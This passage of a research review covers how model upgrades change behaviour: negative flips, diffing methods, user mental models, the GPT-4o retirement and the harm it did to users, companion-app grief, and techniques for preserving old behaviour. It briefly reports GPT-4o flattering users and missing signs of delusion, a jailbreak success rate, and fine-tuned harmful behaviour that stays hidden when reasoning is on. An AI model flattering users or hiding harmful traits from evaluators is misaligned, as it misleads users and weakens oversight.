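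With GPT-5 mini, exact match with the human grades under UMBRELA fell from 60.3% to 38.7% on the 2020 set, but the correlation with those grades hardly moved (0.550 to 0.544). This suggests that the model ranked passages nearly as well as before but set the cutoffs between grades differently, rather than becoming much worse at judging relevance. The effect is still severe for a deployer whose software acts on the exact grade.

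Yu and colleagues also looked for the causes of negative flips within the Gemini Flash line by having Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' reasoning in nearly 12,000 cases. Under UMBRELA, the most common fault was focusing too much on one keyword or detail (31.3%). Under EXAM, the most common fault was that the newer model graded marginally relevant passages too strictly (33.3%), and in 18.3% of cases its reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it. These explanations are tentative, because a model from the same line produced them and the researchers checked only 50 by hand.

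The evidence that upgrades cause flips is stronger. Three repeat runs with the Gemini Flash models changed exact match by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades could still have changed between runs without moving the total, and Yu and colleagues did not repeat the runs for GPT. The study also covers only one task with two prompts, so its percentages can't be used to predict results in other deployments.

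### Changed behaviour and lost capability

In July 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers between March and June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the first version of Chen and colleagues' study tested only primes, this change in GPT-4's usual guess looked like a severe loss of ability.

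Chen and colleagues later tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The choice of composites explains at least part of their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, more than half of which are even. Both results fit a March version that spotted easy factors and otherwise answered "prime". The June version mostly didn't reason step by step as instructed, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

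Narayanan and Kapoor's main point was that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing capabilities. A model acquires most of its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Cheaper, more frequent fine-tuning then affects which of them appear in response to a given prompt, so a model may still have an ability that an old prompt no longer brings out.

The study's programming test supports them. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers were correct, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. James Zou, a co-author of the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse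 over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

The distinction between a changed behaviour and a lost ability matters to a deployer mainly because it affects the fix. A new prompt or a line of code that strips formatting marks can restore a behaviour, but not a missing ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the product is broken in either case until someone repairs it.

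### Measuring behaviour that has no right answer

Some behaviour that people rely on is neither right nor wrong. In interviews for *Zeno* (2023), one practitioner described having to switch from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's after an update stopped Google's from transcribing filler words such as "um". Most customers would probably consider this an improvement, but the team's product needed the filler words.

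To measure such behaviour, a deployer has to choose something countable and compare it between versions. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show how much these counts can move in three months:

| Behaviour | What they counted | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Answers in square brackets exactly as instructed | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusals | Survey questions on which it gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
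| Length | Characters in replies to sensitive questions | over 600 | about 140 |
| Tool use | Questions that a Wikipedia-searching agent answered correctly | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Safety | Sensitive questions it answered directly under a known jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

Some of the counted failures were formatting problems. The June version did put its answers in square brackets, but it capitalised the first letter, and that alone counted as a failure. The agent's poor result in March was also partly a formatting problem. In one example, GPT-4 found the right answer, but the agent software could not read it.

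Changes in tone and free-text quality are harder to count. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest scoring each old and new reply against a reference text, then reporting how many replies got worse and by how much on average. Both figures are needed because the count includes replies whose scores fell only slightly. For multiple-choice questions, they also count cases where both versions give wrong answers but the answers differ. Users may have learned to work around the old mistake but not the new one.

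Usama and Qadir measure whether an update changes behaviour outside its intended area. Before training, the developer states which kinds of input the update should affect. Any decision that changes on other inputs counts as leakage, even if the change is an improvement. The comparison does not require knowing the correct answers, so a deployer could run it on ordinary traffic. Usama and Qadir tested the method mainly on multiple-choice questions. When they trained two models on medical or legal material, accuracy in other fields changed by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers in those other fields switched between right and wrong.

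Safety behaviour needs especially careful testing because the changes that matter may be small. A test of 300 prompts can find no new harmful replies even when their true rate is about 1%. Kaplan recommends that testers state how large a change they could have missed. To see what a careful test would detect, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

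Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so they are weak evidence of how often real upgrades have such effects. But they are a good reason to test safety with reasoning both on and off, especially since providers change default reasoning settings between versions. The shift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and a single overall safety score would not have shown it.

### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

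All of these measurements require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, wanted a report that would tell users where an upgrade had helped or hurt, including in places they had not thought of. They looked for slices, which are groups of cases with something in common, such as black-and-white photographs. Their method has three stages:

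1. Discovery: software groups similar cases on which the two versions perform differently, and suggests a description for each group.
2. Attribution: a person checks a sample of cases to see whether the description fits, and corrects the description or the group.
3. Release: the provider publishes the slices as a searchable list, to which users can add their own.

Eyuboglu and colleagues applied this to six real updates, three to image-tagging services and three to language models. The image taggers had 63 statistically significant losses on particular slices, although two of the three improved overall. Google's service became over 60 points less accurate at detecting stop signs. An update to GPT-3 raised its average score on question answering, making 21.2% of answers better but 14% worse. The losses on slices of the language tests were too small to be statistically significant.

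The lists were far from complete. For the image taggers, the slices explained only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the update affected individual cases. Eight people who develop or use such services tried the prototype and stressed the need for openness about updates. That group is too small to show whether a published ChangeList would prevent failures.

More recent methods use language models to propose the differences. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by topic and collect replies from both versions. One model reads about 20 pairs of replies and suggests a difference in plain language. Another model scores how well each reply to a new set of prompts fits that description, without being told which version wrote it. The method keeps only differences that pass a statistical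 test, set so that at most about 5% of those kept should be false. When Pope and colleagues secretly gave one copy of a model a personality, such as a particular political outlook, the method identified it in every run.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a similar approach to compare a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. They sent both versions 1,000 prompts from real users and found changes that Google had not documented. The preview was less conversational and more structured. It used tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. They confirmed these figures by checking the text directly. Both changes would matter to a deployer whose software displays plain text.

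These methods can miss a change if the prompts don't bring it out. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method they compared found this assumption, because it almost never showed in replies to ordinary prompts. Comparing the models' internal workings might have revealed it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends such comparisons to models with different designs, which matters because a new release often has a new design. But comparing internal workings requires access to the weights, which deployers of closed models do not have. They can improve their chances of finding the changes that affect them by running the text-based methods on prompts from their own deployment.

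## How upgrades affect the people who use a model

A deployer with a test suite can count negative flips, but most people who use a model have no test suite. Over weeks or months, they develop a rough sense of which answers to accept and which to check. Researchers call this a mental model, and an upgrade can make part of it wrong without the user noticing.

### How a more accurate model can make the pair perform worse

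In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who receive recommendations from an AI system but make the decisions themselves. They give the example of a doctor whose system predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

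An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. A globally compatible update is right wherever the old version was right, whether or not the user trusted it. Few updates fully meet the global standard, so a compatibility score measures how close an update comes. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which *MUSCLE* calls backward trust compatibility. It doesn't account for what users do with the answers. A new error does little harm if the user always double-checks that question, but much more if the user has stopped checking.

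*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the researchers' shorter paper, describes a game they paid online workers to play to test whether compatibility matters in practice. Each worker judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, only where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

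The model, Marvin, was right 80% of the time until an update halfway through raised this to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin might, for example, fail only on small blue squares. Others got an update that introduced errors in new places. Compared with having no update, workers earned more with the compatible update and less with the incompatible one, because they had to learn Marvin's faults again even though it had become more accurate.

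The payments help explain this. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the upgrade was worth at most 15 cents, while accepting just one wrong recommendation from Marvin cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work. With a milder penalty, the extra accuracy would have made up for the disruption sooner.

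They also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The scores may be this low partly because the first classifiers had so little training data. But large losses also occur with language models. In the search study described earlier, GPT-5 mini got about half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o mini had got right.

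### Evidence from language models

Few comparable experiments exist for language models. In a direct test, people would use one model long enough to learn its faults, and researchers would then replace it and measure how well the people and the new model perform together. Each available study covers only part of this.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The study separated what people asked for from how they worded it. Each person's wording settled within three to five sessions, and phrases used early on were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When 246 users of GPT-3.5 tried GPT-4, their wording began to vary again, about as much as a newcomer's. This suggests that a new model can loosen old habits. But these people chose to switch, and the study did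 not measure whether they got better answers.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an image-making experiment in which participants using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than those using the weaker DALL-E 2, and the gap grew with practice. People can therefore learn to get more out of a better model. However, each participant used only one model, so the experiment did not test how people change habits they formed on an older one.

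Trust seems to adjust more slowly. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people kept misjudging when to rely on an overconfident system even after its stated confidence had become accurate. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), users take longer to readjust their trust when they cannot tell how an update has changed a model's reasoning.

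Chatbot users probably have a harder time learning when the model makes mistakes than the workers in Bansal's game did. Marvin's errors followed two or three visible features, and the game showed workers the result after every object. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may never find out that the summary left out a clause.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no deprecation period. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models. Many people had never moved off GPT-4o, the default, and had missed a year of improvements.

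Users protested at once. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. But in September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

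On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for tone. It also reported that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring the model would let it focus on the models most people used.

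The 0.1% still using GPT-4o could be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage is also a weak measure of demand. GPT-4o was restored only for paying users, so if the percentage is a share of everyone on ChatGPT, the total includes many people who could not have chosen the model. The percentage also does not measure how much the remaining users depended on it.

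According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models whose improved personality it had cited, from ChatGPT on 11 March. Anyone who had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 had to switch again within four weeks.

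### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said its removal without notice was "a huge blow".

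Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests a better replacement alone would not have satisfied everyone.

Wu followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting reached its peak around the final retirement in February. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and 22,879 of them gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. These were the most common reasons, with some posts giving two:

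- Trust, emotional support or continuity of a relationship: 37%
- The model's style and the quality of its replies: 31%
- Users' rights: 29%
- The lack of an adequate replacement: 28%

Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared working history. These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using 200 posts, and found moderate agreement.

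Both studies sampled people who had joined a protest, and the posts in Lai's study came from just 381 accounts. The studies are good evidence of what the protesters valued, but they cannot show how common such losses were among all ChatGPT users.

### Grief when companion chatbots change

Research on apps that sell companionship supports the view that the grief was real. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users of the companion app Replika, recruited through Reddit forums. These users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. Forum members are probably among the app's most devoted users, so the result may not hold for others.

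In February 2023, after Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic role play worldwide. People could still talk to their companions, but the companions now answered sexual advances with "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after the update and found more mourning and signs of worse mental health afterwards. They think users felt they had lost the original companion.

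Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that people judge whether a changed system is "the same one" by its appearance and voice, its usual behaviour and its history with them, and give these unequal weight. Ru has not tested the theory, which mainly concerns robots, but it would explain why keeping old conversations did not console some GPT-4o users. One of the forum posters in Lai's study had a companion named Rui and wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

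*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026), the broadest study, identified 30 changes or shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and tracked the language of related Reddit communities daily. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after these events. Several of these increases were larger when a change removed more of what had sustained users' relationships with the AI, or when the company gave less help with the transition.

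However, the study included a change only if there was documented evidence that users had reacted badly, unless the change was a complete shutdown or a loss of access. It therefore can't show how often updates cause distress. It also measures what communities post, so some of the rise could come from distressed people posting more while contented people stay quiet.

### The case against keeping GPT-4o

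Some of what people valued in GPT-4o may have been bad for them. Willison reports that in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. An April 2025 update had also made GPT-4o too flattering, though OpenAI soon reversed it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its training had not reliably made it behave as it should.

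Sycophancy can harm even users who aren't emotionally attached to a model. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices' beliefs about a programming problem before and after they used a chatbot, and concluded that sycophantic models mislead them. Users misled in this way might well rate the model highly.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a large protest is poor evidence that a model was good for its users. But it isn't evidence of harm either, because people also protest losing something that helped them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought some isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. None of these studies measured whether GPT-4o's users were better or worse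 off overall.

In its retirement notice, OpenAI justified the withdrawal by citing low usage and better replacements, and did not mention harm. Its remedies have to support those two claims.

### Do settings, overlap and warnings help?

Style settings are the easiest remedy. ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm, which may be enough for someone who mainly missed GPT-4o's tone. The settings are less likely to help someone whose prompts relied on how GPT-4o interpreted vague requests. A blind comparison between GPT-4o and a successor set to "Friendly" would show how much of the difference remains, but OpenAI's notice doesn't mention such a test.

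A longer overlap gives people time to adapt their working methods. After GPT-4o returned, paying users had about six months with both the old model and its successors, and by the end few people still chose GPT-4o. Yet the second protest was larger than the first. The overlap may have helped people who needed time to adapt their prompts, but those who wanted GPT-4o itself had no reason to switch during that time. Altman's promise may also have encouraged them to stay.

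In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. It is unclear whether fifteen days' notice does much for someone who has talked to a model for a year.

Telling people when a model will change also doesn't correct their mental models of it. The doctor in Bansal's example needed to know that the errors had shifted to elderly patients, much as a pilot changing aircraft needs training in how the two differ. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites evidence that just telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures, but that trust is useful only if the new model warrants it.

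Letting people return to the earlier version is the most direct remedy. Replika did this in March 2023 for users who had joined before February. De Freitas and colleagues reason that people who can restore the original companion are less likely to feel they have lost it, and so should mourn it less.

### What people rely on and what providers should keep

Changing a behaviour that people rely on will cause them some difficulty, but the provider may still be right to change it. A stray line break has no value in itself, but software may depend on it, so a provider that removes it should tell deployers. A provider should remove false praise even though it may matter a great deal to the person who receives it.

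Warmth in a model's tone is easy to confuse with flattery because the two often appear in the same reply, but only flattery changes the model's judgment. A provider could test them separately by giving the old and new versions the same bad business plan, checking whether each one endorses it, and asking people to rate the tone. If the new version is colder but no more honest, the provider cannot justify the change in tone as a gain in honesty.

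Losing a behaviour can be just as hard for users when there is a good reason for removing it. In October 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide had led to legal and regulatory pressure, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Do and colleagues note that some users found this highly distressing, although the company meant it as a safety measure. Keeping the old behaviour available during a long transition makes little sense in such a case, because it would prolong the danger. The company has to rely instead on clear warning and practical help for the people who lose access.

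## Methods for keeping old behaviour in a new model

A provider that wants to keep an old behaviour can train the new model to reproduce it, keep the old model running for some requests, or write the behaviour down and test every version against that description. Deployers can rewrite their prompts, but training requires the model's weights, so deployers of closed models largely depend on the provider to do the training.

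### Penalising new errors during training

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the right answer. Ordinary training doesn't use the old model, so an error counts the same whether or not it is a negative flip, meaning a case the old version got right. Xie and colleagues wanted the lowest possible loss with no negative flips. They could not train directly on the number of flips, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number the same, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust them.

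They replaced the count with a smooth measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's:

total loss = usual loss + α × KL(old ‖ new)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the old model gave 90% to the correct one of two labels, the divergence is about 0.23 when the new model gives that label 60% and about 0.79 when it gives 30%. The number α sets how much agreement with the old model matters compared with ordinary accuracy. Researchers call this kind of training, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities, distillation.

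Xie and colleagues applied the penalty only to cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong at that point in training, so it didn't train the new model to copy old mistakes. Averaged over seven language tests, this reduced negative flips from 4.3% to 3.0% of cases when they retrained the same kind of model, and from 4.6% to 2.9% when they moved to a larger one. Accuracy rose by more than a percentage point in both cases. A majority vote of five new models, trained without using the old one, did better with the same kind of model (1.9%) but worse with the larger one (3.6%). It also requires the deployer to run five models for every request.

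A penalty that is too strong can prevent the model from learning the intended change. Usama and Qadir trained two models to file science and technology news under "Business", and tried to limit other changes with a related form of distillation. With a light penalty, the models learned the new rule but still changed about 4.5% and 7.5% of their decisions on unrelated questions. With a penalty ten times as strong, they barely learned the rule.

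### MUSCLE

Echterhoff and colleagues extended distillation to generated text. Their method, MUSCLE, is for deployers who fine-tune an open-weight model for a particular task. Such deployers often leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. A new base model needs a new adapter, and MUSCLE adds a further round of training:

1. Train a task adapter for the old base model and another for the new one, using the same examples. This gives an old and a new task model.
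2. Copy the new adapter. The copy will become the compatibility adapter.
3. Continue training the copy on the same examples. At each token, check whether it predicts the correct next token. If it does, move its probabilities towards the new task model's. If it doesn't, move them towards the old task model's.
4. Deploy the new base model with the compatibility adapter. The old model is no longer needed.

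On a test of everyday physical reasoning, MUSCLE's rule in step 3 reduced negative flips by 34%. Learning from the old model on every token reduced them by 26%. Learning from it only where it was right, which would be the obvious choice, reduced them by 20%.

Echterhoff and colleagues tested updates from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and from Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, all with 7 billion parameters (weights), and two updates of Microsoft's small Phi models. The tasks were commonsense questions, school maths and summaries of conversations. These four results show how much the benefit varied:

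| Update and task | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, commonsense | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, commonsense | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, maths | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, maths | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40% reduction in negative flips, comes from the Llama result. Some of that reduction came from higher accuracy. By Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for both versions' accuracy, the reduction was about 21%. MUSCLE did worst when the old model was weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, and learning from it made its successor less accurate.

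MUSCLE requires an extra round of training for every task but adds no hosting cost or delay once the model is in use. It also needs both versions to split text into the same tokens, so Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that changed the vocabulary, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that gain new categories. Adding categories narrows the margins between the existing ones, so a small shift can turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one. Protecting the old margins reduces these flips but can leave the new categories poorly learned. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates transplanting parts of one model version into another to restore a lost ability without retraining. This relies on the ability being concentrated in a few of the model's layers.

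### Predicting flips and falling back on the old model

A deployer that can't prevent negative flips could keep both versions and send the old one the requests the new one is likely to get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests whether anything measurable at request time can identify those requests.

One study covered six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, Gemma 1.1 to 2, and Llama 2 to 3. Its main conclusions come from the first five. The Llama 2 to 3 update was a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (maths), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). On MATH, Mistral v0.3 failed 55% of the problems that v0.2 had solved, even though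 its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

Sheng and Lu compared two families of signals:

- Single-model signals measure how uncertain one version is. The main one is confidence, the probability that a model gives to its chosen option or, for longer replies, its average log probability per token. Others are the gap between the top two options and how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt.
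- Cross-version signals measure how much the two versions differ on the same input. They include the difference between their answer probabilities, the difference in how likely they find the same reply (likelihood drift), the divergence between their next-token probabilities (token KL), and how far their internal representations have moved.

They first predicted flips from the new model's confidence alone, then added each signal to see whether the predictions improved. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

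No signal was best on every benchmark. Confidence was best on multiple choice, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and was usually enough on GSM8K. Likelihood drift and token KL improved predictions for three of the five main updates on MATH, and helped most often on programming. But on HumanEval, adding token KL raised the score by 0.23 for Gemma and lowered it by 0.08 for Mistral. These figures are unreliable because each HumanEval result is based on only 10 to 17 flips. Combining several cross-version signals rarely worked better than using the best single one. Low confidence from the old model predicted flips fairly well on multiple choice but at close to chance on HumanEval, so the flips were not simply cases where the old model was already unsure.

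All these scores apply only when the old model is known to have been right, which a deployer handling live requests doesn't know. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, including those the old model got wrong, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The difference in answer probabilities scored higher (up to 0.77), but it mainly shows that the answer has changed, not which version is right.

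Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback that sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Sending a random 10% would have caught about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using a cross-version signal | Change in accuracy with the cross-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
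| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma fallback clearly improved accuracy, by about three problems out of 164. In the other two cases, the fallback discarded enough correct new answers to offset the flips it repaired. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployer choosing in advance would probably do worse. They present the fallback as a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

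Hosting costs are considerable because cross-version signals require the old model to process every request, not just the 10% that it ends up answering. For longer replies, the new model must finish before the router can evaluate its answer, so some users wait for two replies. The signals depend on internal states and full output probabilities, which closed services generally don't provide. A deployer that rents its models can fall back on the old one only until the provider retires it.

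Routing requests by topic is a simpler method. Usama and Qadir tried sending only requests within an update's intended area to the updated model, which leaves behaviour elsewhere exactly as it was. But the model that sorted the requests recognised only 63% to 77% of those in the area, and 10% to 25% of the intended change was lost.

### Keeping the old model until the new one passes

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes using the old model for every request until tests show that the new one is acceptable on each important group of cases, or slice. The deployer sets in advance how much worse the new model may be on each slice.

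Release decisions depend heavily on whether the evidence must show that a new model is harmful or that it is acceptable. In one simulation with 32 slices, the new model had become slightly worse than acceptable on one. A rule that released any model not shown to be harmful let it through 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance on every slice.

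That protection delays upgrades. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real digit-recognition data, it kept the old model every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average, because there were too few test cases to prove the new one acceptable. With their most general statistical bound, if the two models score exactly the same, it takes about 2,400 test cases per slice to show that the new one is no more than 5 points worse. For a tolerance of 1 point, it takes about 60,000. Sharper statistical tests need fewer cases, but a deployer with many small groups of users may never have enough.

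### Written specifications and personality settings

A behaviour specification is a written description of how a provider's models should behave. The provider trains and tests each version against it, so a new model has a standard to meet without being tied to the old model's answers. OpenAI's Model Spec is one example.

Guo and Wolfe (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026) tested several OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using 596 short conversations graded by GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Instant in 82%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe expected some improvement just because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

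The later scores are close together, which is some evidence that a shared text keeps general conduct within limits. But total scores don't show which conversations each model complied in, so GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could have different results in anywhere from 2% to 24% of them. Two replies that both comply can also differ in length or layout. The test used simple everyday requests, so it shows little about long or unusual ones.

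Other evidence is limited. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how consistently models followed their own provider's specification, using a model from the same provider as the judge. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. These scores compare companies rather than successive versions of a model. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their specifications.

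A specification adds no hosting cost and does not slow replies, but someone has to write and maintain the tests. It keeps behaviour steady only as long as its text stays the same, and OpenAI revised its specification in August 2026.

A provider can keep a personality setting such as "Friendly" across several versions, but each new model may reply in a different tone under the same setting. To keep the tone steady, the provider would have to adjust the instructions behind each setting until people gave the old and new models' replies similar ratings for tone.

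### Preserving old behaviour without old faults

A new model that faithfully copies an old one also copies its faults. MUSCLE is partly designed to do this. Wherever the adapter is wrong, it is trained to match the old model, even if the old model was wrong too, so that any remaining mistakes are familiar ones. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the old model's biases could pass to the new one in the same way, but they did not test for this. If OpenAI had distilled a successor from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, the successor would probably have flattered users too. Falling back on an old model brings back its faults directly.

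Xie and colleagues' penalty avoids much of this because it applies only where the old model was right. But it requires known right answers, which don't exist for tone or style.

Usama and Qadir propose preserving behaviour selectively, a method they call anchoring. As in their test for leakage, the developer first declares the area that the update is meant to change. Training then combines the new task with a penalty, like the one above, for departing from the old model on a sample of ordinary requests. The developer doesn't need correct answers for those requests. Anchoring applies the penalty to the traffic that the developer wants to protect, whereas the distillation that had blocked their news-filing rule applied it to the prompts that were supposed to change.

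On one model, the news-filing update changed 21.8% of decisions outside the news category. Anchoring reduced this to 1.6% and kept the new rule intact. Part of the gain arose because the science label was always option D and the model had learned to avoid the letter D everywhere. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, anchoring still reduced the unwanted changes from 7.9% to 1.8%.

Anchoring reduced the intended improvement when that improvement was small. Medical training raised the same model's accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 points without anchoring and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with it. Without anchoring, the training also improved accuracy in other fields by 1.1 points. Anchoring removes such benefits along with the harm, and it preserves any fault that the developer didn't think to declare.

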